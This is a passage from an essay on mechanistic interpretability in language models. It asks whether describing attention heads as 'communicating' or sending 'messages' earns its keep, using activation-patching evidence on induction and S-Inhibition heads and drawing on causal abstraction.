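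Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real problem. A method should carry over if it has found structure the model uses elsewhere, but not if it has exploited a quirk of the proxy, so the pragmatist still has to ask what is really in the model. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more practical complaint that if work on a model's internals has to compete with methods that ignore them, only work that beats those methods will survive, whether or not anyone learned anything from it.

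A pragmatist can answer the first objection by testing on more varied tasks. But a description that keeps predicting correctly under new prompts and new swaps does what causal abstraction requires of a true description, so the two standards should agree more often as the tests become more varied. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that seem identical until someone brings a magnet near. Likewise, two accounts of a model may be equally good for now because nobody has tried the intervention on which they differ.

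A description in terms of messages can still be useful when it is false. Steering a model along a direction that activates a dormant pathway might give an engineer reliable control over its behaviour, even if no component writes to that direction in normal use. It would then be false to describe the direction as the message that tells later components "John came first". A true description may also be of little use. If two heads are really linked but three other heads supply the same signal, knowing about the link may not help someone who wants to change the model's answer.

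### Taking the word out

To find out whether a communicative word is doing any work, rewrite the sentence without it and ask which predictions disappear. "The previous-token head tells the induction head which token came before" might become "The previous-token head's output changes where the induction head attends". The second version is weaker, because someone who accepts only that version has no reason to expect any of the following:

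- A copy of the trace from another writer would work just as well.
- A forged trace would mislead the induction head in a predictable way.
- The induction head's mistakes would follow the trace and not the text. If the trace said "dog" where the text said "cat", the head would treat the preceding token as "dog".

Not every use of such words makes predictions like these, as some examples from earlier show.

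| Original sentence | Without the communicative word | What the rewriting loses |
|---|---|---|
| Components communicate through the residual stream | Components affect one another through the residual stream | Nothing |
| Receiver heads receive information from broadcasting sentences | Some heads concentrate their attention on a few sentences | The prediction that altering those sentences would mislead later reasoning through these heads, which nobody has tested separately |
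| The S-Inhibition heads tell the name movers which name to avoid | The S-Inhibition heads' outputs change where the name movers attend | All three predictions, two of them with good support |

Experimenters replaced the output of head 8.10, an S-Inhibition head, with a vector of their own, and the name mover responded to this message from a different source. When they substituted outputs from sentences with the opposite order of names, the model preferred the wrong name, as expected if those outputs act as false messages. The third prediction has weaker support, because nobody has corrected the misleading signals that the S-Inhibition heads seem to write on some unaltered prompts.

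This third prediction also needs a standard for what counts as a mistake, and Geiger and colleagues show that causal abstraction doesn't supply one by itself. A previous-token head might write the trace for "cat" after both "cat" and "cats". One account is that the head records the preceding token, sometimes incorrectly. Another is that it records the preceding word without marking plurals, and so makes no mistakes. The second account fits every swap at least as well as the first. If fit were the only standard, no signal would ever be false, because we could always redefine the algorithm to include the error.

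They suggest two reasons why the less accurate account might still be the better explanation. It may be simpler, and so more likely to predict new cases well. Or the larger system may treat the deviation as an error and tend to correct it. A finished language model doesn't usually correct its own heads, but training might have corrected them. If writing "cats" after "cats" would lower the loss, more training should make the head behave more as the first account describes. This gives some sense to the idea that the head is *supposed* to record the exact token.

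Another problem with the rewriting test is that a variable would pass it if, for example, line 3 of a computer program set it and line 9 used it. Another line could set the variable just as well, a wrong value would cause errors in line 9, and those errors would depend on the variable rather than the facts. So the three predictions distinguish a stored value that stands for something from mere influence, but not a message from a variable.

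A variable must meet at least two further conditions to be a message. The writer must have access to something the reader lacks, and training must have fitted the writer and reader to each other. Researchers can often establish the first condition from the architecture. No swap on the finished model can establish the second, because every swap would give the same result if an engineer had set the same weights by hand.
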